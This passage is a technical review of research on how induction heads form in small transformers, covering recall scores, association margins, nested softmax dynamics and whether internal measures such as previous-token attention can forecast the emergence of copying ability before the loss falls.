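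The early signal can appear with limited data. In a related test of a one-step estimate, Bietti and colleagues averaged over batches of 8,192 characters and found that a few batches, or tens of thousands of characters, were enough to extract useful associations from the evenly mixed input. Higher dimensions made this easier.

The same step also stores associations that the mechanism doesn't need. Under even attention in the first layer, every position from the answer onwards carries a faint record of the answer. $W_O^2$ therefore learns to convert the record of a character, as well as the character itself, into a prediction of that character. This extra link has strength $\tau\eta/(NT)$, where $\tau$ is the expected value of $\sum_{t=t_o}^{T}1/t$ and $t_o$ is the answer's position. The factor $\tau$ is about 0.7 if the answer is halfway through the sequence and about 1 if it is equally likely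 to be anywhere. Later, when the model attends to a position that holds B and a full record of A, the matrix would raise A's logit almost as much as B's. *Birth of a Transformer* suggests that training may remove these links once attention becomes more selective. The recall score can't be used to check whether this happens, because its test inputs contain only the characters' own vectors.

### How the signal reaches the attention matrices

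Once $W_O^2$ raises the logit of whatever the model retrieves, attending more to the answer reduces the loss. The second attention matrix, $W_K^2$, needs some way to recognise the answer's position, and the faint records from an untrained first layer provide one. The answer's position carries a record of the trigger at a strength of $1/t_o$. Positions before the trigger carry no such record, and positions after the answer carry a fainter one. The gradient therefore links the trigger's embedding in the query to the trigger's record in the key. After one step, the strength of this link is roughly

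$$\frac{\alpha\,\eta}{NT}\cdot\frac{C}{T},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta}{NT},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength already stored in $W_O^2$ and $C$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ were zero, this gradient would be zero too. A random $W_O^2$ does pass some gradient back, but not in a direction that favours the right matches. This is the likely reason that the attention matrices learned nothing in the freezing experiment until $W_O^2$ had its associations.

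The argument is also idealised. With the same step size and $C$ close to one, the link in $W_K^2$ has a strength of about $6\times10^{-13}$, which would be enough for perfect recall in exact arithmetic. In single-precision arithmetic, softmax would round all the attention weights to the same value. Bietti and colleagues note that a large enough step would widen the gap between attention scores and make attention selective.

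But a strong $W_K^2$ isn't enough. Suppose trigger A first occurs at position 5, its output B is at position 6, and A returns at position 20. If the first layer still attends evenly, position 5 carries a record of A with strength 1/5, and position 6 carries one with strength 1/6. The second layer then attends most to position 5, which holds A. If $W_K^2$ links A to its record with strength 60, position 5 gets 84 per cent of the attention and position 6 gets 11 per cent. The model predicts A instead of B, although both $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ recall everything correctly. Strengthening $W_K^2$ further only makes the model more confident in the wrong prediction.

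The first attention matrix, $W_K^1$, corrects this by concentrating the record of A at position 6. Its gradient is multiplied by the strengths of the other two matrices, so it too gets little useful signal until they have grown.

The derivation explains the order of learning well, but its guarantee doesn't cover the model that Bietti and colleagues trained. For $W_K^2$, the useful signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the error is of order $T/N$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $N$ is the vocabulary size. The signal is certain to be larger only if $N$ is much bigger than $T^2$, which is about 65,000 for a sequence of 256 characters, but the task's vocabulary has only 65 characters. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and say a finer analysis could tighten it. They also simplify the architecture, for example by letting the second layer use only the first layer's output as keys.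 For the actual network, the freezing experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

Dilution by vocabulary size and context length does appear in measured training times. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on an associative recall task that an induction head can solve, and fitted the length of the initial plateau with

$$T_{\text{plateau}}=0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}.$$

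Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs in the context makes it 4.8 times as long. The formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

### Recall ignores the size of the weights

Multiplying a matrix by 0.001 shrinks all its scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the recall score stays the same. The effect on the model depends on which matrix is scaled.

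Suppose $W_O^2$ puts the correct character's logit 10 above the other 64, which gives it a probability of 99.7 per cent and a loss of 0.003 nats. After the reduction, the lead is only 0.01. The probability falls to 1.55 per cent and the loss rises to 4.16, compared with 4.17 for pure guessing. The correct logit is still the highest, so accuracy wouldn't change if nothing else affected the logits. But in 128 dimensions, the rest of the residual stream adds random amounts of around 0.1 to each logit, which would outweigh the lead.

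Shrinking $W_K^2$ does more damage. If the correct position scores 8 and the 19 others score zero, the correct position gets 99.4 per cent of the attention. After the shrinking, it would lose nearly all of that share, and $W_O^2$ would receive an almost even mixture of 20 characters. Accuracy therefore falls as well, and rescaling the logits later cannot restore the lost information.

### Random starting weights can hide real learning

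The idealised calculation starts from zero, but the trained network starts from random matrices, which has the opposite effect on the recall score. If the entries of a random matrix have variance $1/d$, its scores for unit vectors have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.09 in 128 dimensions. For each character, $W_O^2$ has 64 wrong candidates, and the best of them typically scores about 0.2 by chance. An association of $1.2\times10^{-5}$ makes no visible difference to which candidate scores highest.

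If every correct pair has the same learned strength on top of this noise, and the embeddings are exactly orthogonal, the expected results are:

| Learned strength | Recall | Probability of the correct character with perfect attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000012 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 2.3% |

The same first step therefore gives a recall of 100 per cent if the matrix starts at zero, but leaves recall at chance if the matrix starts with random values. When recall stays flat early in training, the learned signal may be growing steadily but still be too small to show above the noise from the initial values. Anyone who saved the initial matrix could check this by subtracting it from the current one and computing the recall of the difference.

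The table also helps interpret the published curves. In those experiments $W_O^2$ started from random values, so its high recall can't have come from associations as faint as those in the one-step calculation. The associations must have grown large enough to outweigh those values. Even so, a matrix with 98 per cent recall could be too weak to reduce the loss much, whatever the attention matrices did.

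These figures illustrate the role of scale and are not estimates of training time. Adding $1.2\times10^{-5}$ per step would take about 25,000 steps to reach 0.3, or about 2,500 with the momentum that Bietti and colleagues used. In their experiment, $W_O^2$ learned its associations within 300 steps. One likely reason for the faster learning is that real triggers are common characters that occur many times in a sequence, so their outputs make up much more than 1/256 of the average that reaches the matrix.

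### The threshold objection

Recall changes only when one score overtakes another, and a sceptic can argue that this threshold alone produces the early rise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, states the general proposition that a benchmark result can jump while the underlying score grows smoothly, if the benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. Zhao credits Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) with raising this concern about language models, where the choice of metric can create some apparent jumps in ability.

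Thresholds can also hide progress. In one of Zhao's examples, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but accuracy stays at zero because a wrong answer is always slightly more likely.

For induction heads, the objection is that recall and performance apply different thresholds to the same gradual growth. An association counts towards recall once the correct score is the highest by any amount. But the correct position must lead by $\ln 255$, or about 5.5, to get half the attention among 256 positions when the other scores are equal. Likewise, the correct logit must lead by $\ln 64$, or about 4.2, to get half the probability among 65 characters. If the lead grows smoothly from 0 to 6, recall will be high long before the model performs well, without any hidden stage of learning in between.

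A recall score averages up to 65 associations in $W_O^2$, and each can switch from wrong to right at a different time. The curve jumps if they all switch together, but rises gradually if rare characters switch later than common ones. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about whether learning is sudden.

The freezing experiment is the best evidence that the associations in $W_O^2$ are real progress, in the sense that later learning depends on them. In that experiment, the attention matrices learned only once $W_O^2$ had its associations, and the choice of metric for $W_O^2$ cannot affect what the other matrices learn.

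This reply is stronger support for the importance of the associations than for the recall score. In the gradient calculation, the signal to $W_K^2$ is proportional to the strength $\alpha$. A matrix with $\alpha=1.2\times10^{-5}$ and one with $\alpha=1$ can both have perfect recall, but the first passes back a signal about 80,000 times weaker. The freezing experiment compared a random matrix with a trained one, which differed in both recall and strength, so it can't separate their effects.

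A further experiment could fix $W_O^2$ at the correct associations with strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, then train only the attention matrices. Recall for $W_O^2$ would be 100 per cent in all four runs. If the attention matrices learned much faster in some runs than in others, strength would be the better progress measure for $W_O^2$.

Zhao recommends several kinds of evidence before attributing a sudden ability to an internal mechanism, including a feature that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes it, another that restores it, and a simple model that predicts when it appears. Freezing a matrix and later releasing it is close to the two interventions, but it acts on a model still in training rather than a fully trained one. The evidence is weakest for predicting when the ability appears, as the step counts above show.

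### Margins measure how strong an association is

A margin keeps the information that recall discards. For input $x$ with correct output $f(x)$, Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, define the margin over a rival output $i$ as

$$m_i(x)=\big(u_{f(x)}-u_i\big)^\top W e_x ,$$

where $e_x$ is the input vector and the $u$ vectors are the outputs. The smallest of these is the margin in the sense used so far.

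Cabannes and colleagues study a single matrix with fixed embeddings, trained with cross-entropy loss. In the simplest case, with two possible outputs, orthogonal embeddings and a zero start, the margin under continuous training satisfies

$$m+e^m=ct+1,$$

where $c$ is proportional to how often the input occurs. Recall is perfect as soon as training begins, since the margin is positive at any $t>0$. The margin itself is 0.44 at $ct=1$, 2.2 at $ct=10$, 4.6 at $ct=100$ and 6.9 at $ct=1{,}000$. The corresponding probabilities of the correct output are 61, 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. Most of the improvement in the predictions therefore happens after recall has stopped changing.

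The formula also explains why associations in one matrix can differ in strength. An input that is ten times rarer takes ten times longer to reach the same margin. The relative gap gradually narrows because later growth is only logarithmic. Bietti and colleagues saw similar differences when they plotted the scores of their trained matrices. The correct scores in $W_O^2$ were nearly equal, as expected with uniformly drawn outputs. In $W_K^2$, they were lower for capital letters, which are seldom triggers, and in $W_K^1$ they were lower for late positions. Recall counts each of these associations as correct, whatever its strength, as long as no rival scores higher.

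When embeddings overlap, learning one association can damage another. Cabannes and colleagues work through a case with two inputs whose vectors have a dot product of 0.95, one three times as common as the other. The first gradient step from zero gives the common input a positive margin and the rare one a negative margin. With continued training, both margins eventually become positive. During the recovery, recall stays at one half while the rare input's margin rises. With large steps, the same interference can briefly raise the loss, even though training is on its way to a correct solution.

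Margins still need a list of target associations, and their effect depends on the rest of the network. A margin of 5 in $W_O^2$ gives the correct character a lead of 5 only when attention is perfect. Margins measure the strength of an association better than recall does, but neither measures how well the whole mechanism works.

### Three strengths that form an induction head

Muşat and colleagues trained a minimal transformer to match items with labels. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the dimension of the embeddings. If the weights start at zero, the gradients are noise-free and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. The strength of the entire mechanism can then be described by 19 numbers, which the researchers call pseudo-parameters.

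The proof uses symmetry. For instance, rotating all the items leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient must also be compatible with every rotation. This rules out almost every pattern of weights, leaving only blocks that are multiples of the identity matrix or of a fixed matrix that connects the positions of items and labels.

Only three of the 19 become large, and together they form an induction head:

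- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item before it, like $W_K^1$.
- $\beta_2$ makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching record, like $W_K^2$.
- $\gamma_3$ outputs the retrieved label, like $W_O^2$.

When the researchers let only these three change, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly earlier. The other 16 are evidently not needed for the head to form.

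Muşat and colleagues count a pseudo-parameter as having emerged when it exceeds 1/2. In a version of the model restricted to these three pseudo-parameters, they prove that the output strength $\gamma_3$ always emerges first, then $\beta_2$, then $\alpha_3$. The order is the same as in the gradient analysis of the trigger-output task, for much the same reasons. Once $\gamma_3$ and $\beta_2$ have emerged, the gradient for $\alpha_3$ becomes strong and it grows quickly.

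A recall score would be nearly useless here. The output block is $\gamma_3$ times the identity matrix, so any positive $\gamma_3$, however small, gives perfect recall. The model still guesses at that stage. With 32 pairs and even attention, the best value of $\gamma_3$ lowers the squared error by only about 1.5 per cent.

One number can describe each matrix only because of the symmetry between associations. In the trigger-output task, Shakespeare's characters have very unequal frequencies, so each association can have its own strength, and a single number per matrix would hide the weak ones. The cut-off of 1/2 is also a threshold, but the pseudo-parameter can be plotted without it.

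### How smooth growth can produce an abrupt change

Muşat and colleagues describe an earlier three-parameter model from Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023). Reddy sets the attention scores directly instead of deriving them from weight matrices, and the three parameters correspond to $\alpha_3$, $\beta_2$ and $\gamma_3$. Reddy attributes abrupt learning to nested logits, where the output of one softmax helps determine the scores that enter the next.

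A small calculation shows the effect of this nesting. Suppose the first layer, the second layer and the output each have the same strength $s$, there are 20 positions to attend to and 65 possible outputs. The first-layer attention $a$, the second-layer attention $b$ and the probability $p$ of the correct output are then

$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+19},\qquad b=\frac{e^{as}}{e^{as}+19},\qquad p=\frac{e^{bs}}{e^{bs}+64}.$$

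This ignores what the model retrieves from the wrong positions. Increasing $s$ gives:

| Strength $s$ | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention | Probability of correct output | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 6% | 1.6% | 4.12 |
| 2 | 28% | 8% | 1.8% | 4.01 |
| 3 | 51% | 20% | 2.7% | 3.59 |
| 4 | 74% | 51% | 11% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 89% | 82% | 48% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 96% | 94% | 82% | 0.20 |

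Recall is 100 per cent in every row. The strengths increase evenly, but the loss falls mostly between strengths of 3 and 5. Probability and loss are both continuous, so a thresholded metric can't have caused this steep drop. Early recall can exaggerate progress, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't show that the later change in the model is also an artefact.

The table doesn't show how sudden the change would be over training time, because the strengths might not grow evenly. In an actual run, each strength also affects how fast the others grow, which could make the transition steeper.

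### Clamping the other parts

An investigator can measure what one part does by supplying the others artificially. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues do this by clamping, which means fixing selected parts of the computation while the model trains. Clamping can provide a working version of a part to find out how much of the delay that part was causing, whereas freezing a matrix at its random starting value withholds part of the mechanism.

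In the nested calculation, for example, the correct output has a probability of 2.7 per cent at a strength of 3. Clamping the first layer's attention to the right position raises this to 6.8 per cent, and clamping both layers' attention raises it to 24 per cent. The first layer's attention therefore accounts for part of the error, the second layer's for more, and the output matrix's limited strength for the rest.

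If the second layer were clamped so that it always retrieved the right character and nothing else, the accuracy of $W_O^2$ would be almost the same as its recall score. The loss under this clamp would also measure the strength of the associations, because it would stay near 4.17 nats if the correct character scored only slightly higher than the others. Comparing the clamped loss with the ordinary loss at each checkpoint would distinguish a weak output matrix from one with strong associations that the model can't yet use because attention hasn't formed.

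## Whether internal measures rise before the loss falls

Suppose a researcher pauses a training run at step 5,500. The model still can't continue a repeated passage, but one first-layer head has begun to put 10 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. The researcher wants to know whether an induction head will form and, if so, when. Curves from past training runs are a poor guide by themselves, because anyone who knows when the capability appeared will usually find some quantity that rose a little earlier.

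*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a rise in internal measures can predict a fall in the loss. It is a single-author preprint, and its experiments used small models and one graphics card. Its rules for judging a forecast are useful even to a reader who doubts its results.

### Rules for judging a forecast

The researcher has to define the event before the runs begin. Howe uses the copy advantage, which measures in nats how much better a model predicts random tokens when they repeat an earlier sequence. The event occurs when the copy advantage reaches 2 nats, making the right token about seven times as probable, at two successive evaluations. An earlier definition placed the event where the copy advantage reached half of its maximum for the run. This failed twice, because a single late outlier can raise the maximum and so move the event.

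Whether an alarm is correct also depends on which behaviour it is meant to predict. Near the boundary between artificial texts that produce induction heads and texts that don't, Aoyama and colleagues found models that had strong induction heads, by both prefix matching and logit attribution, but still repeated tokens inaccurately. In such a run, an alarm that correctly predicts a strong head is a false alarm for accurate copying.

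The alarm rule and its threshold must also come from earlier runs. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the event, and an alarm after the event does not count as a warning. If the capability appears without any alarm, the run counts as a miss.

Counting false alarms requires runs in which the capability never arrives. A run that stopped too early is a poor example because its alarm might have proved correct with more training. Howe therefore built runs in which induction could not develop, by removing either the data or the layer it requires. Research on financial markets shows why such runs matter. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash, but also that seven strong rises had no crash after them, so an analyst who studied only the crashes would have thought the signal perfect. Jäger and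 Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals but never change abruptly.

An alarm based on an internal measure also needs to be compared with the best rule based on the loss. Everyone who trains a model already records the loss, so the internal measure is worth the trouble only if it gives earlier warning.

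### Why a high correlation is not enough

In three hypothetical runs, the capability appears at steps 5,800, 6,400 and 7,000. One warning rule triggers at steps 4,800, 5,400 and 6,000, always 1,000 steps before the capability appears. Another triggers at steps 5,825, 6,425 and 7,025, always 25 steps after. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for both rules because it compares only the order of the runs.

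A long lead also proves little, because an alarm at step 1 of every run would have the longest possible lead but give no information about when the capability will appear. The correlation can't reveal false alarms, because it leaves out every run without an event.

A measure can track a change accurately without giving early warning of it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which addresses a different problem, describes a predictor of how often a model gives misaligned answers during further training. The event was the observed rate first crossing 6 per cent, and the alarm was the predicted rate first crossing the same threshold. In the 24 runs with both crossings, the alarm came before the event in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4, with a median lead of zero.

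### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on one synthetic language, changing only the random seed. The language has fixed pair statistics, and passages repeat at varying distances. The first design let the models succeed with a positional shortcut instead of induction.

The capability emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In all 30 runs, the previous-token score in the first layer reached the alarm threshold of 0.10 before the capability emerged. The median lead was 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15 per cent of the time to emergence. The rank correlation between when the score reached 0.10 and when the capability emerged was 0.977 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

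A rule based on the training loss, with a threshold of 2.077 chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it was 25 steps late, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only basis for the comparison. Under that plan the internal measure did not beat the loss rule, and the preprint reports this as a failed prediction.

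The comparison may still slightly understate how much warning the loss can give. A sweep for the threshold with the best ranking won't necessarily find the one that gives the most notice. A higher loss threshold would trigger earlier, though the ranking might be worse. Reporting the lead and the ranking at every threshold would show how much warning is possible.

Another useful comparison is a forecast that ignores the individual run, as the timing law does. A range of 5,650 to 7,400 steps, set before training started, would have been right for all 30 runs. Howe's forecast, made only when the alarm sounds, is a range of 300 steps, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The alarm narrows the range to about a sixth of its width. That is a real gain, though the seeds didn't differ much to begin with. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum ratio of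 1.3 that Howe had required.

To set the interval's width, Howe used split-conformal prediction, which measures a forecast's errors on one group of runs and uses them to build an interval for new runs. Howe calibrated on 15 of the 30 seeds. With that many runs and a target of 90 per cent coverage, the standard method extends the interval by the largest calibration error. The resulting interval contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. An interval built around the loss alarm did too, but it gave only 50 steps of notice.

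Copying improved slightly before the sharp rise, but the timing of this early improvement had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the event. In these runs, the previous-token score gave information about the event's timing that the early improvement did not.

### Runs in which the head cannot form

Fifteen further models could not acquire the capability, ten because they were trained on the same language without repetition and five because they had only one layer. None triggered the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold.

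Howe had expected the opposite, that previous-token heads would form anyway and cause false alarms. But in a language built only from pair statistics, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one, so a record of the preceding token is useless unless passages repeat.

Howe then made a language in which that record is useful for another reason, because one bit of information about the preceding token helps determine the next token. The alarm sounded between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Natural text resembles this language because the preceding token also helps a model predict common three-word phrases. A high previous-token score alone is therefore weak evidence that an induction head will follow.

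The alarm worked better when it required both the previous-token signal and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Howe had set this combined rule before the runs, and it gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. It ranked ten successful runs perfectly and had a median lead of 1,900 steps (range 1,525 to 2,100).

In the harder language, the combined alarm gave the longest reliable warning, but it is not purely internal, because half of it is a change in the model's predictions. The early rise of the prefix-matching score, which is purely internal, also avoided false alarms and ranked the runs at 0.988, but its median lead was shorter, at 550 steps.

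Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the rate certified, which is too strong for so few runs. Even if the runs were a random sample, zero alarms in 33 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 26 per cent. It would take 59 blocked runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5 per cent. The runs are also deliberately artificial, so their false-alarm rate may differ from the rate in ordinary training.

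### New settings and a proportional gap

Howe froze the original rule, recorded it publicly and applied it to runs with new settings:

| Test | Events inside the 300-step range | Rank correlation | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same type | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 987.5 steps | 0 of 3 |

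These are the strongest results in the preprint, because neither the threshold nor the range could be adjusted to fit the new runs. But both tests happened to leave the pace of training almost unchanged. The gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long when Howe halved the learning rate, and 2.35 times as long with half the batch size. A gap of more than 2,000 steps is far outside the frozen range.

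Expressed as a proportion, the gap was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to emergence, with a range of 0.739 to 0.898. Howe's revised forecast is therefore

$$t_{\text{event}}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}},$$

with the event expected between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. After an alarm at step 5,500, the point forecast is step 6,545.

Howe found this proportion after the fact and then tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the range, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the new range is much wider than the old one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That width of 1,375 steps is almost as large as the entire spread among the original 30 seeds. The five observed ratios, from 1.160 to 1.226, were closer to the point forecast than the range required, but five runs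 are too few to show that a narrower range would be reliable.

Nobody has explained the figure of 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that induction competes for gradient with other structure the model is learning, which would stretch the whole process in proportion.

### Public models and a different task

Howe also looked for the same order in published checkpoints of models trained by others. In five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score rose first. Howe reports that it was 0.37 at 1.07 billion training tokens, when prefix matching was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, prefix matching was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

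The previous-token alarm came before the best loss alarm in four of the five models. But the best loss alarm still came one checkpoint before the change, which was better than Howe had predicted. All five models changed at about 2.1 billion tokens, as expected if batch and context size determine roughly when the change happens, so we can't use them to test whether the score distinguishes early runs from late ones.

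Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At 8 billion tokens, the first generation had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats. Its copy advantage passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a score of 0.22 and no copy advantage at 1 billion tokens, but its next checkpoint was at 21 billion, so induction could have appeared at any time in between. These models support the order of events in ordinary text, but they all acquired induction, so they can't test for false alarms, in which the score rises and induction doesn't follow.

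Howe lists further limits. The controlled experiments cover one capability in synthetic languages, and the first 30 seeds were not a blind test. The advance predictions are in Howe's own public repository rather than an independent registry. Applying the method to another capability would require a known precursor, which most capabilities lack. A laboratory that trains one very large model also has no matching runs on which to calibrate the alarm.

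Attention can also improve during a plateau in the training loss itself. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. They measured the share of attention on the relevant inputs,

$$\mathrm{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|},$$

where $\Omega$ contains the pairs of positions that the correct solution uses. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

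Interventions support a causal role for attention. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by ten from the start of training made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 delayed learning. Using the attention weights of a fully trained model removed the plateau, but using its feed-forward weights or embeddings did not.

The outputs also changed during the plateau. The model soon began to repeat the same token, with about 80 per cent of adjacent outputs identical, and then repeated itself less while the loss was still almost flat. An internal alarm therefore has to outperform measures of the outputs as well as the loss. Gopalani and Hu set no alarm rule for either measure, and their task does not require an induction head.

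### Measures that need no known mechanism

The previous-token score is useful only to someone who already knows how induction works. Several researchers have looked for signals of a coming change that don't require that knowledge.

One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Near a minimum $w^*$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

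$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $m$ is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in simple cases. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, it is 1/4. The second valley is flatter at the bottom and leaves more room for the weight to vary. In practice, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by disturbing the weights randomly around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss increases.

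*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divides training into stages at the points where its curve levels off. Previous-token heads formed mainly from step 6,500 onwards, and induction heads formed in the stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000. The coefficient therefore changed while the mechanism was forming.

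The boundary at step 6,500 came 2,000 steps before the induction stage, but it would have been a poor warning at the time. Locating a plateau requires some of the curve after it, and a plateau doesn't indicate what will form next. An earlier boundary, at step 900, marked the model's shift from pairs of tokens to longer common phrases. The researchers present the method as a way to detect changes that someone must then interpret, and they didn't test it as a forecast.

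The same study found a more suggestive early sign between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues write that this preceded any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. Among results on ordinary text, it is probably the closest to an early signal from the connections themselves. But the researchers identified these heads by what they later became, so someone watching the run would not have known which pairs to follow.

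*Differentiation and Specialization* applies the coefficient to single heads. 

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the coefficient's curves for different heads start out similar and then diverge by type. Induction heads end training with low values, and heads that memorise many phrases end with high ones. This separation was identified after training, so it describes specialisation but does not predict when it will happen.

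A spectral signal gives a clearer lead, though on a coarse time scale. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, collected each head's outputs on 2,000 test sequences and calculated how many directions they occupied:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the collected outputs. PR is 1 if all outputs lie along one direction and 30 if they spread equally over 30. For the strongest induction head in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose before the head's attention became selective:

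| Training tokens | PR | Attention to the correct token, relative to uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 536 million | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu counts the head as formed once the last column reaches 50, and describes the lead as roughly twelvefold in tokens. But the column could have reached 50 at any point between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 12. If this model changed at about 2.1 billion tokens, like the smaller Pythia models, the ratio was about 4.

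Xu reports that the PR signal was high at or before formation in all ten induction heads sampled from three models, typically one or two checkpoints before. Each model had a single training run, and the ten heads were chosen from the finished models. Only about a third of the heads that passed the test at either formation or the end of training passed it at both, so tracing the final heads backwards misses some of the heads that first performed induction. PR also rises in heads that specialise in other things. Xu found the lead in hindsight, set no PR threshold for predicting formation, and did not compare PR with the loss.

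Xu also measured the stable rank of each head's output matrix, which reflects how evenly the matrix acts in different directions. Neither stable rank nor related weight measures predicted which heads were selective for induction, and no correlation exceeded 0.29 in absolute value. These measures can be computed without target associations, but they can't distinguish a matrix that stores the right pairs from one that stores others.

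Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the relation between losses on different tokens. Their influence measure is

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,\ell_j)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\ell_j(w)\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on two tokens and the weights $w$ vary randomly around a checkpoint. If one mechanism predicts many repeated tokens, disturbing it raises all their losses together, and the covariance becomes large.

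The researchers trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They write in the main text that the induction score began to rise right before the influence between repeated tokens did, but in a figure caption they write that the two rose together. Either way, influence did not rise earlier than the induction score, which measures attention directly.

In public Pythia checkpoints, Lee and colleagues saw a change in the influence between repeated pairs in natural text as early as step 128. This is weaker evidence of early induction than it looks, because many of these pairs are also common ones, which a model can learn without using the context.

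Influence may be more useful for deciding when to intervene. In a separate 3-million-parameter model, the researchers gave repeated pairs four times their usual weight for 500 steps at a time. This delayed or prevented the induction head when done very early, but from step 4,000 or 5,000 it made the head form faster than in the unmodified run, where the score peaked at about step 9,000. The influence measure had started to change rapidly after roughly step 2,000, so it helped explain when the extra weight would work, although the researchers didn't define a warning signal or test for false alarms.

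Two recent papers make broader claims about early warning. Yang's *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a ratio computed from hidden states that changes many epochs before downstream metrics do, but the work isn't about induction heads. Hennick and Corlouer's *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026) derives spectral warning indicators in four settings. According to Howe, it reports no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with a baseline. If so, the indicators may well give early warning, but we don't know how early or how reliably.

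Howe's own results on grokking give reason for caution about such signals. A spectral probe that needed no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation. In a confirmation test with rules fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. It had largely been detecting the experimental interventions that changed the time of grokking. The overall size of the weights, another simple signal, worked well in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when interventions held that size fixed.

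### Recall scores as an alarm

Howe's precursor is an attention score, not a recall score for a weight matrix. Its success shows that measuring one part of the mechanism can give useful warning, but not that recall can. The nearest recall score, the one for $W_K^1$, could behave quite differently. For a head to give the preceding token 10 per cent of the attention among 100 positions, that token's logit must exceed the others by about 2.4, if the others are equal. Recall ignores the size of the margin, so it could be perfect well before Howe's alarm.

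Recall of the other matrices might rise earlier still. In the runs without repetition, first-layer heads never learned to attend to the preceding token, which suggests that they do so only when a later layer can use the result. In the gradient calculation for the trigger-output task, $W_K^1$ is also learned last. If the same order holds in Howe's models, the output associations were forming before the alarm, and measuring them would have given more than 975 steps of notice. This is a conjecture, since Howe did not measure those associations.

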